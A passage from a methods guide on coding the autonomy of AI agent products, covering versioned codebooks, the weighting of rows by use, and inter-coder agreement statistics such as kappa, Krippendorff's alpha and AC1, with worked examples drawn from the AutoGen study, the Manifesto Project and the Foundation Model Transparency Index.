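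Each row should link to an archived copy of its source and quote the sentence that supports the code, because vendors rewrite their web pages without changing the address. For example, Claude Code sessions through Amazon's cloud service start in Manual mode in an older copy of Anthropic's documentation, but in auto mode in the current version. The older copy also listed deletion of critical folders, such as the home directory, among the actions that no mode approves automatically. Users can now turn off the approval prompt for these deletions in bypassPermissions mode. A row coded from the older copy would appear wrong if it linked to the live page, even though it was correct when coded. Staufer and colleagues archived all their web sources for the 2025 Index.

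When a new version comes out, the coder checks the row again. If nothing has changed, the coder updates the date of last confirmation. If a code has changed, the coder leaves the old row as it was and starts a new one. The exact date of the change may be unknown. If the checks took place on 1 August and 1 October, the coder should record that range instead of assuming that the old setting lasted until the second check.

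Codebooks change, so every code about an agent should include the version of the codebook that the coder applied. CAMEO's codebook has gone through several dated versions, and Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* notes that the March 2012 version was not fully implemented in the dictionaries that coding programs use. Reporting only that a dataset "uses CAMEO" therefore doesn't identify the rules that produced it.

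Suppose the first version of the codebook counts review by a model as approval, and 24 of 40 products qualify. The second version counts only review by a person, so ten of the 24 drop out and the share falls from 60% to 35%, even though no product has changed. If coders applied the new rule only to new rows, the result would look like a rapid move away from human approval. To avoid this, they have to recode the old rows from the archived evidence or mark a break in the series.

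Recording more basic facts can prevent some of this work. If one column records who reviews the action (a person, a model or nobody), researchers can recalculate the approval code under either definition. The earlier release should remain available under its own version number, so others can reproduce results based on it.

### Weighting rows by use

Counting every row equally gives vendors with many modes too much influence. In three of Claude Code's six rows, the agent can edit a project file without approval. Suppose the only other product in the dataset has one mode, which always asks for approval. Then three of seven rows, or 43%, allow unapproved edits. If each product counts equally, the figure is 25%, the average of one half and zero. This is the same problem as ACLED's 21 events from one report, since the total depends on how finely coders divide what they record.

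Weights based on use would better reflect what people experience, but few vendors publish them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Weighting by sessions would therefore make unrestricted use look much less common than weighting by users who have ever tried it.

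Old weights can also mislead. Anthropic published the 25% figure a week before auto mode became the default on three plans, and some people who used to bypass prompts may since have switched to auto mode. Applying the figure to rows from December would assume that nobody had switched. Demarest and Langer describe a similar argument among conflict researchers about a proposal to correct newspaper counts of protests with weights from police records in four Swiss cities. The objection was that such weights could increase bias in other places. The dataset should keep its weights in a separate table, with a date, source and unit for each, so that researchers can leave them out.

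## How is agreement between coders measured?

Before anyone relies on a codebook, at least two coders should apply it to the same configurations without seeing each other's answers. All the usual agreement statistics assume this independence, which the AI Agent Index's review lacked.

Suppose two coders each assign an autonomy level to ten configurations. The codes here are invented:

| Configuration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
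|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | L2 | L2 | L3 | L3 | L4 | L4 | L4 | L5 | L5 | L5 |
| Coder B | L2 | L3 | L3 | L3 | L4 | L4 | L5 | L5 | L5 | L4 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching codes divided by the number of cases. Seven of the ten match, so it is 70%.

Some matches would occur even if neither coder had read anything. Two coders who each wrote "Required" at random 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two coders, subtracts this chance agreement:

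κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each category. Coder A used L2 for 20% of cases and coder B for 10%, so by chance both would use it on the same case 2% of the time. Adding the products for L3 (0.2 × 0.3), L4 (0.3 × 0.3) and L5 (0.3 × 0.3) gives p_e = 0.26. Kappa is then 0.44/0.74, or about 0.59, which means the coders achieved about 59% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

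### Giving credit for near misses

All three disagreements in the example are between neighbouring levels, but ordinary kappa would be the same if they were further apart. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that depends on its size:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average penalty for the pairs of codes the coders gave, and D_e is the average penalty expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, describes the two common penalties. A linear penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the codes, and a quadratic one grows with the square of that distance. In the example, weighted kappa is 0.74 with linear penalties and 0.86 with quadratic ones.

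Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − D_o / D_e, but D_e is calculated from all the codes pooled, regardless of which coder gave them. With squared distances, D_o is 0.3, because three of the ten pairs differ by one level. The pool of 20 codes contains three L2s, five L3s, six L4s and six L5s. D_e is the average squared difference between two codes drawn at random from this pool, which is about 2.29. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.3/2.29, or about 0.87.

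Alpha is much higher than the unweighted kappa of 0.59 because coders working at random would often have been two or three levels apart, whereas these coders never differed by that much. Suppose instead that they had disagreed on three configurations by giving L2 and L5 to the first, L4 and L3 to the second, and L5 and L4 to the third, while using each level as often as before. Percent agreement would still be 70% and kappa 0.59, but alpha would fall to 0.52.

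Squared distances treat the levels as evenly spaced, which nobody has shown for L1 to L5. An ordinal version of alpha avoids this assumption by basing the distance between two levels on how many of the pooled codes lie between them. It gives 0.86 in the example, so the assumption matters little here.

Alpha can be high even when coders agree poorly on a particular boundary between levels. Suppose a regulator wants to know only which configurations are at L5. The two coders agree on that question in eight of ten cases, and kappa is 0.52. Researchers should therefore also calculate agreement on any yes-or-no question that readers will use the levels to answer.

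### Several coders and missing codes

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders. For each case, researchers work out the share of pairs of coders who agree:

P_i = Σ n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of coders and n_ij is the number who put case i in category j. If two of three coders agree, one of the three possible pairs matches and P_i is one third. The average of P_i over all cases replaces p_o in the formula for kappa. Chance agreement is Σ p_j², where p_j is the share of all codes that fall in category j.

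Fleiss' kappa treats categories as unordered and needs the same number of codes for every case. Krippendorff's alpha works with ordered or unordered categories and allows the number of codes to vary between cases, but it leaves out any case that only one coder has coded. James calls alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two coders use unordered categories and code every case, but the two can differ slightly in small samples. In the example above, alpha for unordered categories is 0.61, compared with 0.59 for kappa.

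In an autonomy dataset, "No information" is a code and should not be confused with a missing code, which is one the coder never entered. If coder A finds a statement about approval and coder B enters "No information", they disagree about the evidence, and treating B's answer as missing would hide that disagreement. It is better to report agreement on whether the sources contain an answer, and then agreement on the answer itself among cases where both coders found one.

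Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, matches coefficients to designs along these lines:

| Coders and codes | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Same two coders on every case, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Same two coders on every case, ordered levels | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| Three or more coders, unordered categories, same number of codes per case | Fleiss' kappa |
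| Three or more coders, ordered levels | Ordinal alpha |
| Missing codes, or a varying number of coders | Krippendorff's alpha |

None of these fits the AI Agent Index's ranges without adaptation, because two ranges, such as "L1 to L4" and "L2 to L4", can overlap without being identical. The simplest solution is to record the lowest and highest levels as separate entries and calculate ordinal alpha for each.

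Researchers often choose a coefficient that does not fit their data, or leave it out. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related systems, published between 2022 and 2026:

| What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| No agreement statistic | 26 |
| A coefficient that did not fit the design | 11 |
| Percent agreement only | 5 |
| A suitable coefficient without a threshold or rationale | 2 |
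| A suitable coefficient, properly explained | 11 |

Five of the 11 mismatches were unweighted kappas or similar statistics applied to ordered scales. Four others measured agreement between repeated runs of one model, with no second rater.

The scan doesn't show how common these problems are in the field, because Caban picked papers to cover different kinds of failure. Some of the 26 also had little to report. One is SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades programming agents by running software tests, and Caban acknowledges that agreement between raters is undefined when grading follows a fixed rule. Five of the 55 papers involved no rating at all, and leaving them out lowers the overall failure rate from 80% to 78%.

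Caban also tested the scan's reliability by having three language models code the same papers. The four raters agreed well on which coefficient a paper had used (α = 0.834), but much less on whether it was the right one (α = 0.536). Depending on the rater, 61% to 84% of papers failed. The count of 26 is therefore more dependable than the total of 44 failures.

### Three raters and ten AutoGen applications

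Cihon and colleagues (2025) tested agreement on autonomy directly. For *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents out of language models. They read the source code without running the applications and gave each one a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
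|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | Isolated from the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on length | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
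| Observability | Dashboards or explanations | Logs | No logs |

The raters looked for particular settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's parameter for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and these values correspond to the three scores for human involvement. In the consensus scores, eight of the ten applications could run any code, and seven never consulted the user.

Cihon and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 across all attributes, which they describe as substantial agreement between raters. Kappa was highest for orchestration (0.67), followed by human in the loop (0.65), environment (0.60) and observability (0.47), and lowest for actions (0.30).

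The consensus scores suggest that raw agreement was about the same for actions and orchestration. A reader can estimate raw agreement (p_o) from a published kappa and the share of cases in each category, using p_o = p_e + κ(1 − p_e), where p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For actions, eight applications were in the higher category and two in the middle, so p_e is about 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With a kappa of 0.30, raw agreement is about 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32, or 78%. For orchestration, the applications split two, five and three, which gives a p_e of 0.38 and raw agreement of about 80%.

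These are approximations, because they use the consensus in place of each rater's own scores. The individual scores show that raw agreement, averaged over pairs of raters, was exactly 80% for both attributes:

| Attribute | Scores in the commonest category | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 25 of 30 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Environment | 20 of 30 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
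| Orchestration | 16 of 30 | 80% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Human in the loop | 23 of 30 | 87% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Observability | 13 of 30 | 67% | 0.47 | 0.77 |

Raters agreed equally often on actions, environment and orchestration, but kappa ranges from 0.30 to 0.67 across the three. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and this correction is large for actions because most of the scores were "higher".

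Since lower, middle and higher are ordered, ordinal alpha suits these data better than Fleiss' kappa. Using alpha changes measured agreement most for observability, from 0.47 to 0.77, because every disagreement on that attribute was between neighbouring scores. Agreement is still lowest for actions, where one rater gave an application called Sibyl System the lowest score and the other two gave it the highest.

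The overall kappa is 0.64, but the separate kappas for the five attributes average 0.54. Pooling the attributes lowers the estimate of chance agreement because "higher" is common for actions and rare for observability. The raters' knowledge that the attributes differ therefore raises the overall kappa, but it is little evidence that they can tell one application from another. A dataset should report agreement separately for each entry in its codebook.

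An average over raters can also hide who disagreed. The three raters gave 50 sets of scores, of which 16 were not unanimous. In 12 of those 16, the same rater differed from the other two. The other two agreed with each other on 46 of the 50 sets. Reporting agreement for each pair of raters would show this pattern.

### When nearly every case gets the same code

The low kappa for actions is an example of the kappa paradox, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. When one category is much more common than the others, kappa can be low even if the coders nearly always agree.

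Suppose two coders check 100 products for agents that can spend money without approval. Each finds five, but only two products are on both lists. The coders agree on 94 products, the two on both lists and the 92 on neither. They would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. If each coder had answered yes for half the products, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

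Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when coders disagree about how common a category is. Suppose two coders agree on 60 of 100 products. If both code 70 products as "Required", kappa is 0.05. If one codes 70 as "Required" and the other codes 30, kappa is 0.31, because coders who use a code at such different rates are less likely to agree by chance.

Kappa is undefined if both coders give all products the same single code, because the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating AI answers, points out this problem. It could easily occur in a small dataset if every vendor required approval for payments.

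Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, which *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* describes as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

p_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (K − 1)

K is the number of categories, and π_k is the share of codes in category k. This p_e shrinks when one category dominates, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. In the payments example, AC1 is 0.93. The difference between kappa and AC1 can be just as large in real data. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) answered yes to one question about AI output in 11.8% of cases. Kappa for yes-or-no answers was 0.411, and AC1 on the same answers was 0.846.

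Zec, Soriani and colleagues recommend using AC1 in all cases in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017). They had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Their answers were more evenly split on whether a trial was of good quality, and the two coefficients for that question were nearly the same (0.74 and 0.75).

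However, the low kappa in this study reflects a real problem. All three evaluators agreed on 48 trials (84%). In the other nine, they chose "community" ten times in total, so only one trial can have received that label from two evaluators. Anyone who used these codes to find community trials would get a very different list from each evaluator, and AC1 doesn't reflect this.

Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the two coefficients behave too differently to be interchangeable. For the same raw agreement, AC1 rises as one category becomes more common, while kappa falls. For example, among the three AutoGen attributes with 80% agreement, AC1 is 0.77 for actions, 0.73 for environment and 0.71 for orchestration, the reverse of their order under kappa.

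They also object that AC1 can be well above zero when the coders' answers are unrelated, whereas kappa is zero. Two coders who each write "Required" at random 90% of the time would have an AC1 of 0.78.

Some researchers adjust kappa instead. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa beside the ordinary one for its two rarest codes. With two categories, the adjusted figure is 2p_o − 1, or 0.88 in the payments example, so it gives no information beyond percent agreement.

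For rare codes, the most useful figure to add is agreement on the rare code alone. In the payments example, the coders used that code ten times in total, and four of those uses were on the two products where they both used it. Agreement is 40% on the rare code, compared with 97% on the common one. A buyer can understand these percentages without knowing how either coefficient works.

Ordered scales have a similar problem when the cases are too alike. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the coherence of AI-written justifications. Their averaged ratings were within one point of each other in 92% of cases, but alpha was −0.043. The paper attributes the low alpha mainly to a narrow range of scores, which left little variation for the annotators to agree about.

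The choice of products can therefore change alpha even if the coders are equally careful. In the invented example at the start, alpha with squared distances was 0.87. If the dataset had included only configurations 5 to 10, which both coders placed at L4 or L5, alpha would have been 0.39. A dataset limited to highly autonomous agents will tend to have a lower alpha than one that also includes simple chat assistants, so the difference is not evidence of worse coding.

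### How many cases to code twice

An agreement coefficient from a few cases is very uncertain. For Cohen's kappa, a rough standard error is:

SE ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

At the invented example's rates of 70% agreement and 0.26 chance agreement, ten cases give a 95% confidence interval for chance-corrected agreement of about 0.21 to 0.98. Thirty cases would narrow the interval to between 0.37 and 0.82, and about 150 would reduce the margin to 0.1 either way.

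Percent agreement is no more certain. Ding and colleagues reported 50% agreement on the autonomy of ten research systems, which is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

Adding coders makes an estimate of agreement more precise, but the number of cases still matters. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet (2020) simulated seven coders sorting cases into five categories, with a true kappa of 0.56. The simulated variance implies a margin of error of about ±0.22 with ten cases and ±0.11 with thirty.

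Researchers also need the right standard error for kappa. Gwet warns that many researchers and the statistics program SPSS use a 1979 formula that is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement beyond chance. In the simulation, 95% confidence intervals based on that formula contained the true kappa only 60% of the time with ten cases and 56% with fifty. Intervals based on Gwet's own formula, which measures how much agreement varies from case to case, contained it 93% and 95% of the time.

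Gwet's formula, applied to the AutoGen raters' individual scores with the small-sample multiplier from the simulation, gives kappa intervals of 0.28 to 1.00 for orchestration and 0.07 to 0.53 for actions. The two kappas differ by 0.36, with an interval of about −0.11 to 0.83. Ten applications are too few to establish that actions are harder to code than orchestration.

These intervals are also valid only for a random sample of independent cases. Six rows for different modes of Claude Code are not independent, because a coder who misreads one page of Anthropic's documentation may code several of them incorrectly. It would be better to sample products, code every configuration of each sampled product twice, and calculate the interval by resampling whole products.

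### Are the usual cut-offs justified?

Many researchers describe kappa with labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary. Under Krippendorff's stricter standard for alpha, values of at least 0.800 support reliable conclusions, and values between 0.667 and 0.800 support only tentative ones.

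The same study's agreement can be acceptable under one standard and too low under the other. The overall kappa of 0.64 for the AutoGen applications is "substantial" for Landis and Koch but would fall below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. The result also depends on the coefficient, since ordinal alpha for all 50 sets of scores is 0.74, which would meet that minimum. The Landis and Koch labels don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* and to Vach and Gerke.

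Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores about safety or fairness, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or legal compliance. It makes sense to require more agreement when more depends on the codes, but the exact numbers are conventions. In a related recommendation, Caban describes 0.70 as a round number set slightly above Krippendorff's minimum. James reports that other researchers reject universal cut-offs and prefer to compare a result with the agreement achieved by repeating the same coding task. That isn't yet possible for agent autonomy, because hardly anyone has coded the same products twice.

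A cut-off should also apply to the codes that researchers publish. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.571, below Krippendorff's minimum, but the analysis used averages of several annotators' grades, which had a reliability of 0.802. Under the standard formula for averages, three coders with an individual reliability of 0.571 would reach about 0.80. Averaging reduces only errors that differ between coders, so if all three count a second model's review as human approval, their average will also be wrong.

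Whether coders agree well enough depends on how the dataset will be used as well as on the coefficient. If two coders make occasional mistakes in opposite directions, the mistakes can cancel out, and the dataset may still give a good estimate of the share of products that require approval for payments. But the same mistakes could be serious for a hospital looking up one product. For such lookups, the dataset should show how often coders agreed on that entry and flag any row where they initially disagreed.

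Researchers who set a minimum level of agreement should apply it to the lower end of the confidence interval. If two coders have a kappa of 0.80 on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, they would both need to code the same set of about 80 cases before the lower end of the interval reached 0.667.

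## Why do coders disagree, and what reduces it?

A low kappa shows that two coders disagree but not why. Disagreement has four common causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

Coders may disagree because they find different sources. For example, Anthropic's March announcement and its current documentation differ on whether Claude Code asks before every shell command.

Coders may also read the same source differently. For example, someone reading quickly could mistake Claude Code's `default` setting for the mode in which new sessions start.

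Even careful coders disagree when the codebook's rules are vague. For example, if they must record whether an agent can "spend money" without approval, one coder may count renting a cloud server by the hour and another may count only purchases.

Finally, some cases don't fit the scale. ChatGPT Agent sometimes goes ahead when its requests for feedback get no reply, so "Required" is wrong, but "Not required" groups it with agents that never ask. Coders who think neither answer fits may choose more or less at random.

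| Cause | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Different sources | A written search procedure and a shared archive | Clearer definitions |
| Different readings | Training, quoting the deciding sentence, more coders | More sources |
| Vague rule | A new rule based on things coders can observe | More careful reading |
| Case doesn't fit | A new code, a split question or a flag for ambiguity | More training |

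Researchers can test which cause matters most in two stages. Two coders first search separately and code the same configurations, say 40 of them. Both then receive everything that either found and code the configurations again, still without talking. If they agree on 24 the first time and 32 the second, about half of the 16 original disagreements came from differences in what they found.

For the other eight, the coders compare the sentences they relied on. If the sentences differ, at least one coder probably missed or misread something. If they chose different codes from the same sentence, the problem is more likely to be the rule or the scale. The second round slightly overstates agreement because the coders have already seen the products, so a new pair of coders would give a cleaner comparison.

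### Finding the evidence

Most reliability tests don't cover how coders search for documents. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which codes testimony about abuses, explains in *Data coding and inter-rater reliability (IRR)* that it gives several coders the same document and compares their results. This tests reading and classification well, but coders can pass it and still find quite different documents when they search for themselves.

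Coders can also overlook relevant information in a document they have been given. Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen (2011) had coders pick out relevant events from the UN Secretary-General's reports on peacekeeping operations. Demarest and Langer report that independent coders both identified only 18% to 41% of the events. If the coders had then classified 90% of those shared events identically, a paper that measured agreement on the shared events alone would have reported 90%, even though only 16% to 37% of all events would have appeared in both sets of records with the same code.

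The team responded by having its leaders mark the relevant events before assistants coded them. This stops assistants from disagreeing about what to include, but any event the leaders miss is missing from everyone's records. Two leaders would have to mark some of the same reports independently to find out how often that happens.

Coders of protests in Western European newspapers did better. Both coders found about 60% of events in one project and 70% in its successor. Demarest and Langer add that coders probably overlook small events more often than those in the headlines, so the errors don't cancel out. Coders of AI agents could also err mostly in one direction. For example, a vendor may announce on its front page that the agent asks before acting, but list the exceptions in an administrator's guide. Coders who miss the guide will record the product as more closely supervised than it is.

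*Best practices in the collection of conflict data* (Salehyan, 2015) discusses how to select sources and code their contents. *Lessons from the Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project* (Hensel and Mitchell, 2015) recommends developing a search strategy and consulting a broad range of sources. For agents, the strategy could list the pages to open for every product, the search terms to try and the time to spend before entering "No information". Coders should use this strategy to find pages during the reliability test, because supplying the pages would leave the strategy untested.

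### Party manifestos and a single coder

Political scientists have closely studied coding errors in the Comparative Manifesto Project, which codes parties' election programmes. Coders divide each programme into short statements and assign each one to a policy category. Researchers place the party on a left-right scale by subtracting the share of left-wing statements from the share of right-wing ones.

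Dividing a text into statements is difficult, even before coders choose categories. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides (Benoit, 2011), gives an example from a New Zealand manifesto. One sentence calls joblessness a waste of productive effort and supports full employment and the dignity of labour. The manifesto project's master coding splits it into three statements, coded as productivity, economic goals and support for labour groups. The next sentence rejects unemployment as a tool of economic management. The master coding also assigns this sentence to labour groups, although a careful coder could defend economic goals. When coders divided the project's test document themselves, the number of statements they found had a standard deviation of 19.

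Nearly every manifesto has had only one coder, so the published data contain almost no disagreements to measure. In *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) therefore had trained coders code sample texts again. They compared the results with the project's "gold standard" and estimated how often coders put statements from each category into each of the others. They found misclassification to be "a serious and systemic problem" and advised the project to simplify its categories significantly.

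Benoit's slides show how large the effect can be. The test coders, 17 for one text and 12 for another, received text already divided into statements, so they could not disagree about where to divide it. Even so, in one comparison the master coding gave a left-right score of 25.2, while the test coders' median score was 5.96. By that median, a party that the master coding places clearly on the right would look close to the centre.

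Random mistakes can move a score towards the centre even when coders favour neither side. A manifesto with 40% right-wing statements, 15% left-wing and the rest neutral scores 25 (right minus left). If coders code 30% of the right-wing statements as left-wing and 30% of the left-wing ones as right-wing, the shares become 32.5% and 22.5%, and the score falls to 10. This happens because the same error rate moves more statements out of the larger group than out of the smaller one.

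The master coding may be wrong as well, since one expert, Andrea Volkens, produced it. When most trained coders depart from it in the same direction, the fault could be in the instructions or the master coding. Öberg similarly objects that ACLED researchers, when comparing conflict datasets, used their own data as the reference point instead of an independent record of what happened. For agents, a logged test of the product can often provide that record.

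The project also reported its coders' reliability as the correlation between a coder's category percentages and those in the master coding. This correlation can be high even when coders disagree about individual products. If two coders each mark 20 of 40 products "Required" but only ten products are on both lists, their percentages are identical, yet they agree on only half of the products, the rate expected by chance.

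Hiring more coders helps correct for careless reading. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit, Conway and colleagues gave political texts to large numbers of non-experts and got results comparable to those of experts. But Demarest and Langer warn that reliability statistics can't detect a misreading that all the coders share.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The closest AI example with a published agreement rate is a yearly study of how much AI developers disclose about their models. Its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator, and before any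 discussion they agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. The rate was 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024.

A reader can estimate kappa from the published averages. Company replies raised the average score by nearly 10 points, to about 41 out of 100, so the scorers first awarded roughly 31. If both scorers said yes about 31% of the time, they would agree on 57% of pairs by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.75. That is good, but disclosure is probably easier to code than autonomy, as it was in Ding and colleagues' small test.

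Both scorers worked from the same report on each company, so the 89.4% doesn't measure how consistently people find the information. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the team searched public sources and had an AI agent do the same search. The agent found relevant information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found information the agent had missed on 8. Not all of it would have changed a score, but a single search clearly missed a lot.

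The team and the agent also missed different things. The team was better at finding details that required a close reading of a few long documents, while the agent was better at finding facts scattered across many pages. Wan and colleagues checked the agent's results by hand, because some looked relevant but weren't, and then combined them with the team's.

The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators and 9 unchanged ones. The team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older indicators. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a clear but incomplete description of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for late in training. Clearer rules may explain why agreement rose, though the companies and their reports changed too.

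The new indicators also make the fall in the average score, from 58 to about 41, hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency declined, and they have some direct evidence, such as AI21 Labs no longer disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. But the average also fell because some questions became harder and the set of companies changed. Improving a coding scheme can make its results less comparable with earlier ones, a dilemma Benoit calls "The Big Problem". A dataset of agent autonomy could reduce this problem by applying both the old and new codebooks to the same sample of products.

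### A procedure for double coding

A team coding agents could work in this order:

1. *Pilot the codebook.* Two coders independently code about ten products, including some awkward ones, and then discuss every disagreement.
2. *Revise the rules.* The team rewrites unclear entries, adds examples and records what it changed.
3. *Code a fresh sample.* The coders search for sources and code new products without consulting each other.
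4. *Publish agreement for each field.* The team calculates it from the codes as the coders first entered them.
5. *Adjudicate.* A third person settles each disagreement and records the reason and the likely cause.
6. *Keep the original codes.* The released file contains both coders' answers beside the final one.

Demarest and Langer recommend repeating such tests on 5% to 10% of the data throughout a project, because a team that tests only at the end may have to discard or recode much of its work.

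If agreement on the fresh sample is too low, the team has to revise the codebook and draw another fresh sample. It should also publish the failed round, because a poor codebook can pass by chance if it is tested enough times. If a codebook has a 10% chance of passing each test, a team that makes five attempts without improving it has a 41% chance of passing at least once, and a paper that reported only the passing attempt would look convincing.

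In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) criticise the common practice of adjusting the coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, settling the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and then ignoring them in the analysis. They show that this can severely bias the results. Keeping both coders' original codes lets readers check whether a finding depends on how the adjudicator settled the disputed cases.

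Agreement that coders reach through discussion can't count as reliability. Two coders who agree on 60 of 80 configurations can discuss the other 20 and finish with 80 matching codes. The final codes may well be better, because one coder may have noticed a sentence the other missed. They may also reflect who was more senior or more stubborn. Either way, 100% agreement after discussion doesn't show that two new coders using the same codebook would independently give the same answers.

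In the manifesto project's early years, the researchers who developed the categories each collected their own data and secured reliability through intensive group discussions (Volkens 2002). The project later hired coders, who had not taken part in those discussions and needed written instructions. A dataset that will outlast its first team will also depend on coders who missed the early discussions, so it makes sense to run at least one reliability test with coders who had no part in writing the codebook.

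### When a narrower rule makes the data worse

The easiest way to raise agreement is to leave coders less to decide. In an extreme example from Benoit, a rule assigns every statement in a text to "Economic growth: positive", so coders would agree perfectly but the data would be worthless.

A strict coding rule can increase agreement between coders while making their codes less accurate. Suppose two coders use their own judgment to decide whether each of 40 agent products requires approval, and they agree on 32. They then recode the same products, marking approval as "Required" only if the documentation contains the word "approve" or "approval", and agree on all 40. If 12 products that do require approval describe it in other words, such as "confirm", both coders get those 12 wrong. When they used their own judgment, one coder was wrong in each of the eight disagreements, so they averaged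 four errors each, plus any errors they shared. Their own judgment was therefore more accurate than the strict rule if they shared fewer than eight errors.

Some narrower rules do improve the data. Uppsala's conflict coders have to separate deliberate attacks on civilians from deaths in battle. They explain in a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that they do this without trying to establish the attackers' motives. They consider the likely target, the method of attack, the evidence and any credible statements about who was responsible. Two coders can look up this information, and it bears directly on whether the attack deliberately targeted civilians. Coders can just as easily check whether a vendor's documentation uses the word "approve", but that depends on how its technical writers phrase things.

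A codebook for agents could treat "spending money" in the same way, counting any action that leaves the user owing money they didn't owe before. The rented server would then count, and a subscription with a free first month would count only after that month ends. Researchers can check whether a change like this harms validity by testing a sample of products directly. If the new rule raises agreement between coders but lowers their agreement with the tests, the team should go back to the old rule.

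When no rule fits a case, recording the difficulty is better than forcing an answer. *Collecting data on nonviolent action* (Day, Pinckney and Chenoweth, 2015) recommends including a measure of ambiguity in the data. For example, if many coders flag agents that go ahead when nobody replies as ambiguous, the next codebook can give these agents their own code.

### Corrections from vendors

Vendors know their products better than any coder does, so they can point out a page the coders missed or explain that a setting behaves differently on one subscription plan. Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft scores, including those that had not written a report. The companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs' score rose the most, by 19 points.

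Some of those gains were probably corrections of mistakes, and others came from companies publishing something new. Both are welcome in an index meant to encourage disclosure, but a dataset of autonomy has to separate them. If a vendor adds a sentence to its documentation after seeing a draft, the original "No information" was still correct when the coder entered it. The new sentence is evidence for a later date, unless it also describes earlier versions.

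Companies also have little reason to report errors in their favour. Suppose a company deserves 40 points, and the scorers wrongly give it ten points and wrongly withhold ten others, so its total is still 40. If the company reports only the points it should have received, half of the errors are corrected, but its total rises to 50, which is ten points too high. With autonomy, the direction of the bias depends on what the vendor is selling. A vendor that sells to hospitals may challenge every "Not required", while one that promises to save labour may be happy for its product to look more autonomous than it is.

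Companies that cooperate also differ from those that don't. In the 2025 transparency index, the reports the team wrote scored on average about half as much as those companies wrote themselves. Much of the gap arose because companies could include facts that outsiders couldn't find. But the companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators that depend on something already public, averaging 4.6 points against 3.5, so they may already have been more open. Companies may reply even less often about agents, as happened with the AI Agent Index.

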